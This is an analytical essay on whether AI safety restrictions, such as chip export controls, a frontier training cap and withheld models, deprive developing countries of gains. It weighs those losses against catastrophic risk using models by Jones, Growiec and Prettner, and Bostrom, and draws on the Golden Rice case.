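Economists disagree about the inputs. Daron Acemoglu, who pioneered this use of the theorem, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by only 0.66% over a decade. Others assume larger savings or faster adoption and get estimates several times as large. The World Bank used this range of estimates to build scenarios for potential growth in the 2020s, meaning the pace an economy can sustain without overheating.

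| Economies | Without AI | Least optimistic scenario | Most optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 1.2% a year | 1.3% a year | 3.6% a year |
| Developing | 4.1% a year | A smaller gain than in the best case | 4.9% a year |

The World Bank gives no figure for developing economies in the worst case, but Gill writes in the foreword that their potential growth would still rise above its "dismal average" of the early 2020s.

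That reassurance is limited because the method multiplies a positive saving by a positive share, so it can't produce a loss. It leaves out harms such as a call-centre industry shrinking because foreign clients no longer need it, a wave of fraud, or data centres pushing up the price of electricity. The worst scenario is the one in which AI helps least, but a country that earns much of its foreign income from outsourced office work could do worse.

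The method can also miss gains. It counts savings on existing tasks, but the biggest effects of earlier technologies often came from things nobody had thought of yet. The computer revolution led to the smartphone, which gave many people in poor countries their first way to send and save money electronically. Economic output also barely reflects some benefits, such as a child surviving pneumonia because a nurse got good advice.

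Even the best-case gain is smaller than much of the talk about AI suggests. An extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would leave developing economies about 8% larger than they would otherwise have been. That is a lot of money for poor people, but it would not transform their economies. The International Monetary Fund estimates that Sub-Saharan Africa would gain half as much, about 4% over a decade, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year.

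Businesses are more hopeful. Firms surveyed by the World Bank in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand expected AI to raise their productivity by 11% within three years, compared with 7% among American firms. Firms in the six developing countries expected a gain of 2% if AI develops slowly and 21% if it develops fast. These are managers' guesses, and only about a fifth of these firms had recently used an AI chatbot.

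### Wider gaps between countries

Most projections show rich countries gaining more from AI than poor ones. In the World Bank's best case, ten years of AI would make advanced economies about 26% larger than they would have been without it, and developing economies about 8% larger. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points a year to 1.3. Over the decade, they would gain about 13% on advanced economies instead of about 33%, so they would take far longer to catch up.

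Other institutions expect much the same. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modelled a world economy in which countries differ in how much of their work AI can do, how ready they are to use it, and whether they can get the data and technology. They found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which concentrates on Asia and the Pacific, warned that AI could widen the gaps between countries after a long period in which they had been narrowing.

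In the scenario the World Bank considers most likely, the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries still widens from 24 percentage points to 46. Closing the gap by the middle of the century would require much faster adoption than this.

A poor country could reasonably accept the wider gap in these projections in exchange for an economy 8% larger. But the projections weaken the argument that poor countries should adopt AI quickly in order to catch up. If AI widens the gap even in the best-case scenario, quick adoption may only limit how far they fall behind.

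### A century in a decade

The World Bank says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments move fast to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

The claim rests on poor countries' shortage of doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and on the generations it takes to train enough of them. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. If that number grew by 1.75% a year, it would take a century to reach that average. An AI system that gives good medical advice can reach millions of phones much sooner. The World Bank adds that AI is spreading unusually fast. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and computers about 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

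This is a plausible account of how quickly advice could spread, but advice is only part of what a doctor provides. A chatbot can't set a broken leg or perform a caesarean, and its advice to buy an antibiotic is no use if the pharmacy has none. The number of people who open a chatbot also doesn't measure how much their work has changed.

The report gives no calculation for the century figure. Its growth scenario is the closest thing to a test, and it implies a much smaller gain. In the World Bank's best case, an economy grows by 4.9% a year with AI and is about 61% larger after ten years. Growing at 4.1% without AI, it would reach the same size in about twelve years. Health or schooling could improve much faster than output, and AI may advance faster than the scenarios assume, so this doesn't refute the claim. But the World Bank hasn't supplied the evidence needed to use the claim as an estimate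 of what a country would lose by waiting.

In the body of the report, the World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, creating more and better jobs or improving services at scale "is hard to find". The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a more promotional brief on cheap tools that run on everyday devices, is less careful. It says small AI "is already delivering results" and cites AI tutors that give pupils the equivalent of an extra year of school. That matches the result from Ghana, which is about three times the average effect in the World Bank's review.

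Evidence on these gains is limited, as research on health care shows. For the World Development Report, Sautmann and Weinert (2026) searched more than 280,000 papers with help from an AI model and found 9,762 studies of AI-based health tools. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline health workers with real patients and staff in a poor country or another place with few resources. Of those 57, 17 measured whether the tool changed patients' health or the quality, quantity or cost of care.

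In one place, the World Bank says that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. That claim is too broad, because the figure is based on those 17 studies and leaves out good trials in well-equipped hospitals and trials of tools for specialists. For the clinics that supposedly have most to gain from AI, researchers have produced 17 studies that a health minister could use to decide whether to buy it. That is a reason to be unsure how large the benefit is, though an untested tool may still work very well.

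Pilot results often shrink when a programme grows. A pilot tends to have keen staff, working equipment and researchers on hand to fix problems, while a national programme must rely on whatever each district has. Success can also move the shortage elsewhere. If every clinic in a region examined 28 people with diabetes a day instead of 20, the region's eye surgeons would get about 40% more referrals. Where those surgeons already have a waiting list, more people would learn that they were going blind, but the number treated would not rise.

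## How much of the exclusion do restrictions cause?

A restriction has an opportunity cost only if people would have benefited without it. Suppose an international rule delays a better diagnostic model from 2027 to 2032. A clinic that already has electricity, an internet connection and trained staff loses five years of better diagnosis. A clinic that will get those things in 2030 loses two years. One that will get them in 2035 loses nothing, because it could not have used the model before then anyway.

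In general, if the model would arrive in year M without the rule and year R with it, and the clinic has the complements it needs from year C, then

delay caused by the rule = max(R, C) − max(M, C)

where "max" means the later of the two years.

This test gives an odd result when either of two obstacles would block a gain on its own. If a clinic has neither a model nor a power supply, removing only one obstacle won't help it. A treaty's defenders can then blame the missing power line and the electricity ministry can blame the treaty, and both are right about the present year. It makes more sense to ask how a restriction's harm changes over time. A rule that does a country no harm in 2027 may do it a lot of harm by 2035 if the country spends those years building power lines and training nurses.

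The obstacles may also affect each other. A finance ministry has less reason to connect clinics to electricity and the internet if the best models are unavailable, so a restriction could delay those connections as well as access to the models. This effect is probably modest, since clinics have plenty of other uses for both.

### Causes that no safety rule creates

The United Nations panel describes a chain from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. A restrictive regime directly affects the first two steps by stopping a company from building a model or selling it in a country. The later steps depend on money, skills, institutions and people's willingness to change how they work, and they often fail even where no rule restricts AI.

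According to the World Bank, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68% had no consistent internet connection. So at most about a third could have relied on an online tutor in class, regardless of export rules. In the same region, 89% of 10-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, which limits what they could learn from a text-based chatbot.

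Firms surveyed by the World Bank gave lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI. Governments in developing countries named skills and connectivity as obstacles in public-facing services, and data as an obstacle in internal work. These answers may understate the effect of restrictions, since few managers will complain about missing a model that nobody has offered them. But they show that many organisations don't use models already available to them.

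Some tools are missing because nobody would make money from them. Even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French. No rule forbids adapting a model to an African language, but the World Bank points out that doing so may not earn enough to cover the cost.

The World Bank cautions against overstating geopolitics as the main obstacle, because domestic constraints may currently limit many developing countries more. It also warns that cheap access to other people's models may not last.

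### Small AI

Many useful tools don't need a frontier model. *Small AI* is the World Bank's term for cheap, narrow AI tools that run on ordinary devices with little power or connectivity. The hardware a model needs depends mostly on its number of parameters. A model with up to 10 billion parameters takes about 2 to 20 gigabytes of memory and can run offline on a phone or laptop. A model with 10 billion to 100 billion needs a server, which a district hospital could keep on site. Anything larger needs a data centre, and its users need a constant connection.

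Nuru, a phone app, diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf. It works offline, and in tests it was more accurate than agricultural extension officers. A narrow model can also beat a much bigger general one at the task it was built for. In one study, a small model adapted to detect hate speech on Nigerian Twitter did better than a far larger model.

The World Bank uses the term broadly, though. It also counts tools that use a large model in a distant data centre, as long as people can reach them from a basic phone. Only two of its five main examples are clearly independent of the big general models.

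| Tool | What it does | What it runs on | Restriction that could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease from a photograph | Small model on a phone, offline | None of those under discussion |
| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Small model on a phone, offline | None of those under discussion |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' questions in Swahili | Model adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama, on its own server | Limits on open-weight models, for later versions |
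| Rori | Teaches mathematics by text message | Large model in the cloud | A developer refusing service in the country |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions over an ordinary call | Large model in the cloud | A developer refusing service in the country |

A cap on training new frontier models would not take away any of these tools. Small AI therefore supports the case for a cap more than the case for limiting open-weight models or choosing which countries may buy access. However, small models fall furthest behind large ones on complex or open-ended tasks, and a doctor's work includes many of those.

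### American chip controls

The United States has changed its chip rules several times since January 2025. That month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

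About 120 countries, most of them developing, fell into a middle tier. The White House said at the time that buyers in each country could normally import about 50,000 advanced chips in total, and that orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the limit. At about $31,000 a chip, an order of that size would cost more than $50 million. Few universities or hospitals in poor countries would have spent enough for the rule to affect them.

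Exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule therefore did not cause an African laboratory's shortage of computing power in 2025, unless a seller or investor held back because of it during the four months before the deadline.

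In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs these controls, relaxed its policy on exporting some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS had presumed it would refuse such exports but would now judge them case by case, under strict conditions. But in May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stressed that companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo need licences wherever they operate.

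The current rules date from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion rule and restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries it considers security risks. BIS also added requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary thinks these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted. About 600 million people live in the five, and all except Singapore are usually counted as developing countries.

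The new rule also covers some remote use of chips. From 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies from embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each.

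China, the target of these controls, loses the most from them. In the five newly listed countries, the controls make getting advanced chips slower and less certain. Qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so Amazon could fill a data centre in Jakarta with these chips more easily than an Indonesian company could.

An Indonesian nurse who uses ChatGPT will probably not notice the restrictions. An Indonesian start-up that wants its own computing cluster may have to wait for a licence or rent from an American company. Indonesia therefore mostly loses bargaining power. Malaysia may also lose investment, because its state of Johor is South-East Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hub. However, data centres there may do much of their work for customers abroad.

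The embargo list includes some of the world's poorest countries. Johnson puts the list at more than 20 countries, including Sudan, and it has also included Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A hospital in Khartoum would need a licence to buy advanced chips, just as a Chinese cloud company would. For now, the licence rule probably makes little difference to that hospital because war and a lack of reliable power are much bigger obstacles, but the rule would start to matter if those obstacles went away.

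The controls have no end date. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and nobody yet knows how many licences it will refuse in the five countries.

It is also unclear how much of this harm should be attributed to AI safety. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to protect national security by preventing companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits. Johnson links the controls to fears about hacking and bioweapons, but the controls do not limit how capable American companies' models can be. Evidence about the controls therefore applies mainly to policies that deny chips to rivals, and only partly to a treaty that would also bind the United States.

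### Models that companies hold back

Sometimes people have every complement they need and still can't use a model. In *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party*, Mbaya (2026) describes how people in the Democratic Republic of Congo who tried to open Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saw a page saying it wasn't available in their region. Some got round the block with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. In September 2026, the country's digital ministry announced that Claude was officially available, after what it called official outreach to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor the company explained what had changed.

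These users would clearly have had access without the block, because they had the devices, connections and skills and lacked only permission. But it isn't clear that any safety rule was responsible. Anthropic may have been worried about sanctions, fraud or the cost of serving a small market. The block also harmed users less than having no AI at all would have, since some got access anyway and others could use openly available models.

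Companies give safety as a reason for releasing some of their most capable models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners it named were all American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

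Countries without access to a restricted model can still benefit from it. When Microsoft or the developers of Linux use the model to fix a flaw, every ministry that installs the update is safer. Developing countries lose most on software that the organisations with access don't use, such as a national identity database or a local mobile-money system, because those organisations don't have much reason to check it. Even with access, a country would need engineers who could repair the flaws the model found. Many banks in India and Kenya have such engineers, but a small ministry may not.

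A company can keep this kind of advantage only until others catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. Epoch AI used general tests, so the delay may be longer for an unusual skill like finding software flaws. The estimate may also understate the gap because some developers tune their models to do well on well-known tests. Still, it suggests that outsiders may have to wait months for a comparable model, or longer if governments stop anyone from publishing one.

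Companies may also stop publishing open-weight models for commercial reasons. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that were open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Meta had released several strong open models but made its newer Muse Spark proprietary. A smaller share can still mean many open models, though. If the World Bank's figure covers the same 107 notable models that the United Nations panel counted for 2025, about 43 were open.

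The World Bank explains that firms tend to open up a technology when they earn more from related markets than they lose in the original one. If that balance changes, a company may close its next model without any government requiring it. Countries that rely on open models would then be left with the old ones, which could become a serious problem in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep improving.

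### What a cap on frontier training would withhold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave existing models in use, so developing countries would lose almost nothing at first under a cap like the one it proposes. A clinic in Malawi that doesn't yet use the models of 2026 could gain a lot from them before it needs better ones. The same is true of a ministry that could install Nuru or a tuberculosis screening tool next year.

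The loss would grow over time, because frontier models are often the source of later, cheaper ones. The World Bank reports that processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 in late 2024. At those prices, an advice service for farmers that used a thousand tokens per question would have paid about $20,000 for a million questions in late 2022 and $70 in late 2024.

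Models also got smaller. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters and needed a data centre. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was about as capable and small enough to fit on a phone.

Microsoft trained that smaller model, Phi-3-mini, on 3.3 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the training took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The draft treaty would permit a run of that size with inspectors' approval, so developers could go on turning today's large models into small ones.

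But larger models generated part of Phi-3-mini's training text, and small models can't learn this way if the larger ones are never built. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which is one reason AI gets cheaper.

A cap could soon slow the improvement of AI on cheap hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing about $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, the slowdown would begin within about a year. People in countries ready to use better models, such as Brazil and India, would feel it first.

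An earlier cap might already have done some harm. If governments had frozen training at the end of 2021, OpenAI could not have finished GPT-4, which both the Nigerian tutoring trial and the Kenyan business-advice trial used. The Nigerian pupils might have learned less, though the Kenyan business owners would have lost nothing on average.

Missing complements, such as electricity and internet access, may explain why a clinic can't use a chatbot, but they matter much less for things that AI helps scientists invent. Farmers can plant drought-resistant seeds and children can take malaria pills without either.

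A country can build its power lines while a company is still building an AI model, so a delay to the model may make no difference if the power lines are late. But a new drug has to go through discovery, trials, manufacture and delivery in that order. If a drug normally takes 15 years to get from a laboratory to a village, a five-year delay in the laboratory makes it reach the village five years late. The slow spread of medicines to poor countries is therefore no reason to think that a cap would be harmless to them.

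This delay could be somewhat shorter if another stage were the bottleneck. The World Bank notes that a company that uses AI to discover medicines may run out of capacity for human trials. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding more drugs faster mainly makes the queue longer, though better candidates could still replace weaker ones.

It is also unclear how much medical and agricultural research needs models above the cap. AlphaFold is a narrow AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to the United Nations panel, it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use them. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, far below the draft treaty's cap. But training ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more operations than the cap allows.

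The draft's exception for medical developers might not cover researchers who wanted to train a large model to design better crops. Narrow models may also be able to do only part of the research. If general models learn to run whole research projects, from choosing a question to planning the experiments, a cap could do far more harm than AlphaFold's record suggests.

### Golden Rice

People who think caution has caused deaths in poor countries often point to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced in 2000. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children where poor families eat little besides rice. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the crop, and governments required long safety assessments before farmers could plant it.

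*The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because approval of Golden Rice was delayed. Wesseler and Zilberman also modeled why a government would delay a crop whose health benefits seemed so much greater than its costs. They accounted for the possibility that approval would be hard to reverse and that waiting might bring useful information. Even so, waiting made sense only if the government believed that approval would impose other costs of at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

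The estimate is about 140,000 life-years for each year of delay, so the total depends heavily on when Indian farmers could first have planted the crop. Wesseler and Zilberman treated it as available from the early 2000s, but the version announced in 2000 had only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related compounds per gram of rice. Researchers at the seed company Syngenta produced a version with up to 37 micrograms in 2005.

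Breeders then had to cross the new trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2017, Bollinedi and colleagues reported that crossing it into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, produced stunted plants with poor yields. The inserted DNA had disrupted a gene the plants needed for normal growth.

Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding Grain*, made a similar criticism based on the Philippines, where much of the breeding took place. Protesters destroyed a trial plot there in 2013, but Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists caused the delay. They blamed the rice's poor performance in the breeders' own test plots. If they are right, and the same was true in India, then most or all of the 1.4 million life-years would have been lost even with earlier approval, because the crop wasn't ready to plant.

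Regulation may also have slowed the crop's development, which this reply leaves out. In *Regulation Must Be Revolutionized* (2010), Potrykus wrote that Golden Rice had worked in the laboratory by 1999, and blamed the long delay since then on the regulation of genetic engineering. A breeder who needs a permit for every outdoor trial may run fewer trials, and so take longer to discover that a plant grows badly. Regulation may therefore have caused some of the delay that Stone and Glover attribute to breeding, but it is hard to say how much.

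Later events in the Philippines are a clearer case of a restriction keeping the crop from farmers. The government approved commercial planting in 2021, but in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit because of scientific uncertainty about safety. By then, breeders had a variety ready to plant, so anyone who wanted to grow it lacked only permission, like the Congolese users of Claude, and each lost harvest resulted from the ruling. The number of life-years lost to the ruling depends on how many farmers would have grown the rice and whether the children who most needed vitamin A would have eaten it.

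A cap on AI training would be harder to assess than either decision. Officials in India and the Philippines were dealing with a particular crop, and researchers could measure its vitamin content and yields. A cap would stop work on models whose abilities nobody knows, so neither its critics nor its defenders could ever prove whether it had prevented a discovery such as a malaria drug.

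## Can lost gains be weighed against catastrophic risk?

The simplest way to compare the two is to count deaths on each side. Suppose AI would avert L deaths a year, a restrictive regime delays this by D years, and a catastrophe would kill N people. The *break-even risk reduction* is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would make up for the delay:

break-even risk reduction = L × D / N

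The figures in this table are illustrations, not estimates. Each row assumes a ten-year delay and a catastrophe that kills all 8.3 billion people alive.

| Assumed gain from AI | Deaths the regime causes by delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths averted a year, with a tenth of the loss due to the regime | 1 million | 0.012 percentage points |
| 1 million deaths averted a year, with all of the loss due to the regime | 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
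| Nearly all of some 60 million deaths averted a year | 600 million | About 7 percentage points |

In the middle row, the regime's benefit outweighs the lives lost to it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.88%. In the last row, it would have to lower the chance by more than 5 percentage points, which is impossible. Only the assumed gain from AI differs between the rows, and it changes the required reduction by a factor of 600. So two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a treaty if one expects AI to help nurses read X-rays and the other expects it to cure ageing.

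The formula counts every death equally. If the people AI saved would live another 10 years on average, and the average person alive would live another 40, counting years of life instead of deaths cuts the middle figure to 0.03 points. The formula also assumes that the regime removes risk instead of postponing it. If researchers learn nothing during a ten-year halt and companies then build the same dangerous system, people gain ten years of safety and then face the same risk.

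### How much risk growth could justify

Economists have asked how much risk a *social planner* would accept, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who tries to maximise everyone's welfare. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner keeps using AI as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

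Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, because US estimates of the value of a year of life are about $250,000. The left side of the formula is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and an annual extinction risk of 1%. As people get richer, they value their lives more, so v(c) rises, and the planner stops AI when v(c) reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the *curvature of utility*, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. At a curvature of 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. At a curvature of 2,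 welfare has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts at either curvature, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled a single gamble. AI that can do all human work takes over economic decisions, and either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30% for ever. If W₀ is the total welfare of a world without this AI and W₁ the total welfare if the gamble succeeds, the planner accepts any risk below

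1 − W₀ / W₁

With a curvature of 1.5 and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the limit is 0.28%. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) Jones has a similar model of a one-off risk, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. The table shows the highest extinction risk each planner would accept.

| Curvature | Jones, faster growth only | Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner |
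|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | Not given |

At a curvature of 2, Jones's planner accepts about 4,000 times as much risk as Growiec and Prettner's, even though their AI brings much faster growth. Most of the difference comes from an easily missed assumption about the break-even level of consumption, at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. They appear to have used consumption in dollars, which would make life worth living on anything above $1 a year. At a curvature of 1.5, someone that far above the break-even level already has 99.5% of all the welfare that consumption can provide, so no amount of growth could justify a risk much above 0.5%. Their formula would give a limit of about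 6% if today's consumption were 100 times the break-even level, and 20% if it were ten times.

Jones's assumption fails in the other direction. To match American behaviour at a curvature of 2, he has to set the minimum consumption for a life worth living at a seventh of the American level, or about $5,700 a year. Most people in low-income countries consume less than that, so the model implies that they would be better off dead. The model is therefore unsuitable for deciding what risks people in a country like Malawi should accept.

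Jones's version with a curvature of 1 doesn't have this problem, and it supports his suggestion that people in the poorest countries would gamble more to escape poverty. For someone who consumes $2,000 a year, v(c) is about 3 instead of 6. For growth of 10% a year, she would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 3.3%, twice what the average American would accept.

But the growth has to reach her, and in the World Bank's best case, AI adds only 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in developing economies, compared with 2.4 points in advanced ones. With those gains in Jones's formula, the poorer person accepts an annual risk of up to 0.27% and the American up to 0.4%. The poorer person values extra income more, but she gains so much less of it that she has less reason to accept the risk. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model also shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker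 if the economy would grow without advanced AI. The World Bank expects developing economies to grow 4.1% a year without it.

The third column of the table shows what happens if AI saves lives as well as raising incomes. In Jones's model, extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. They are also measured in the same units as the risk, since both concern the chance of staying alive. If AI halves the death rate, the planner accepts a risk of more than 25% even at a curvature of 3. The argument for accepting the risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, far more than any gain measured in trials of AI tools.

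### Bostrom's two answers

In *Astronomical waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that delaying very advanced technology causes an enormous loss, because vast numbers of people could otherwise be living happy lives in space. Yet he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should put all their efforts into safety instead of speed.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Extinction would lose all of it, and a ten-year delay only a hundred-millionth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

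Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached a very different result. He assumed that the average person alive has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

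(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The two papers differ because they count different people. In 2003 Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and most of those people lose nothing if the good future starts a little late. In 2026 he counted only people who exist now. Nearly all of them will die within a century without some medical breakthrough, so a long delay could be almost as bad for them as extinction. He already thought in 2003 that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a "modified version" of his conclusion. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the question of how to minimise extinction risk to future work that "might never get done".

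The 97% figure depends on counting a person's thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first. Someone who reasoned this way would accept a 96% chance of dying tonight for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom himself points out that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that it could still be part of a more complex moral view.

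The 97% also comes from a choice between superintelligence now and never. Jones and Growiec and Prettner compare the same two options. A temporary halt costs much less, and Bostrom has a second model for that case. He lets safety research reduce the risk each year and finds the best time to wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the chance that a person dies in any year without superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400). Roughly, waiting is better as long as another year of research reduces the risk by more than the chance of dying of something else that year. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then under the formula the best time to launch is immediately if the risk today is 10%, after eight months if it is 20%, and after nine years if it is 50%.

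These waits are short partly because the model's near-term death rate is too high. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year gives the right average remaining life, but it stays constant over time, while most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population instead of 2.5%. Using 0.75% in the formula raises the best wait at a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because the population would age in the meantime. Even someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a halt about as long as the one in this section's first example.

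Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a system to test, so he would move quickly until then and pause before using it widely, though he does not recommend a policy. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries.

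How much risk poor people have reason to accept depends on whether they would get the cure. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting it would have a life expectancy of 176 years if superintelligence went well (a tenth of 1,400 plus nine-tenths of 40), which lowers the highest risk she has reason to accept from 97% to 77%. Someone who will never get the cure has no reason to accept any risk.

### Who pays

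A calculation made for a single world planner doesn't show who bears the losses. In the first example, AI would avert a million deaths a year and a regime delays this by ten years, so the break-even figure for the world is 0.12 percentage points. But if all those deaths occur in poor countries with a combined population of 1 billion, the break-even figure is 1 point for those countries and zero for everyone else. A regime that cut the risk by half a point would then benefit the world as a whole but leave the poor countries worse off.

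Lost income is also hard to weigh because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't account for this. It also tends to value lives by what people would pay for safety, and poor people can't pay much. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, or 180 times what an American consumes in a year. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and that spending could remove at most half of it. In his model, the best amount to spend on safety is 15.8% of national output every year, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. When he varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1%, and in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little.

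Jones bases these figures on a representative American. To extend the calculation to the whole world, one can weight each person's dollars according to income. If the curvature of utility is θ, an extra dollar is worth c^(−θ) to a person who consumes c. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone who lives on $2,000 a year as to someone who lives on $40,000, and when θ is 2, it is worth 400 times as much.

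Suppose the world consists of a billion people at each of those incomes, and everyone values the rest of their life at 250 times their annual income. A regime costs both groups money over ten years. In case A, which is invented, each poor person loses $2,000 and each rich person $8,000. In case B, the regime blocks everything AI would add to growth in the World Bank's best-case scenario, so each poor person loses about $860 and each rich person about $56,000.

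| Whose losses count | Break-even in case A | Break-even in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor group only | 0.40 points | 0.17 points |
| Rich group only | 0.08 points | 0.56 points |
| Both, without weights | 0.10 points | 0.54 points |
| Both, with a curvature of 1 | 0.24 points | 0.37 points |
| Both, with a curvature of 2 | 0.38 points | 0.19 points |

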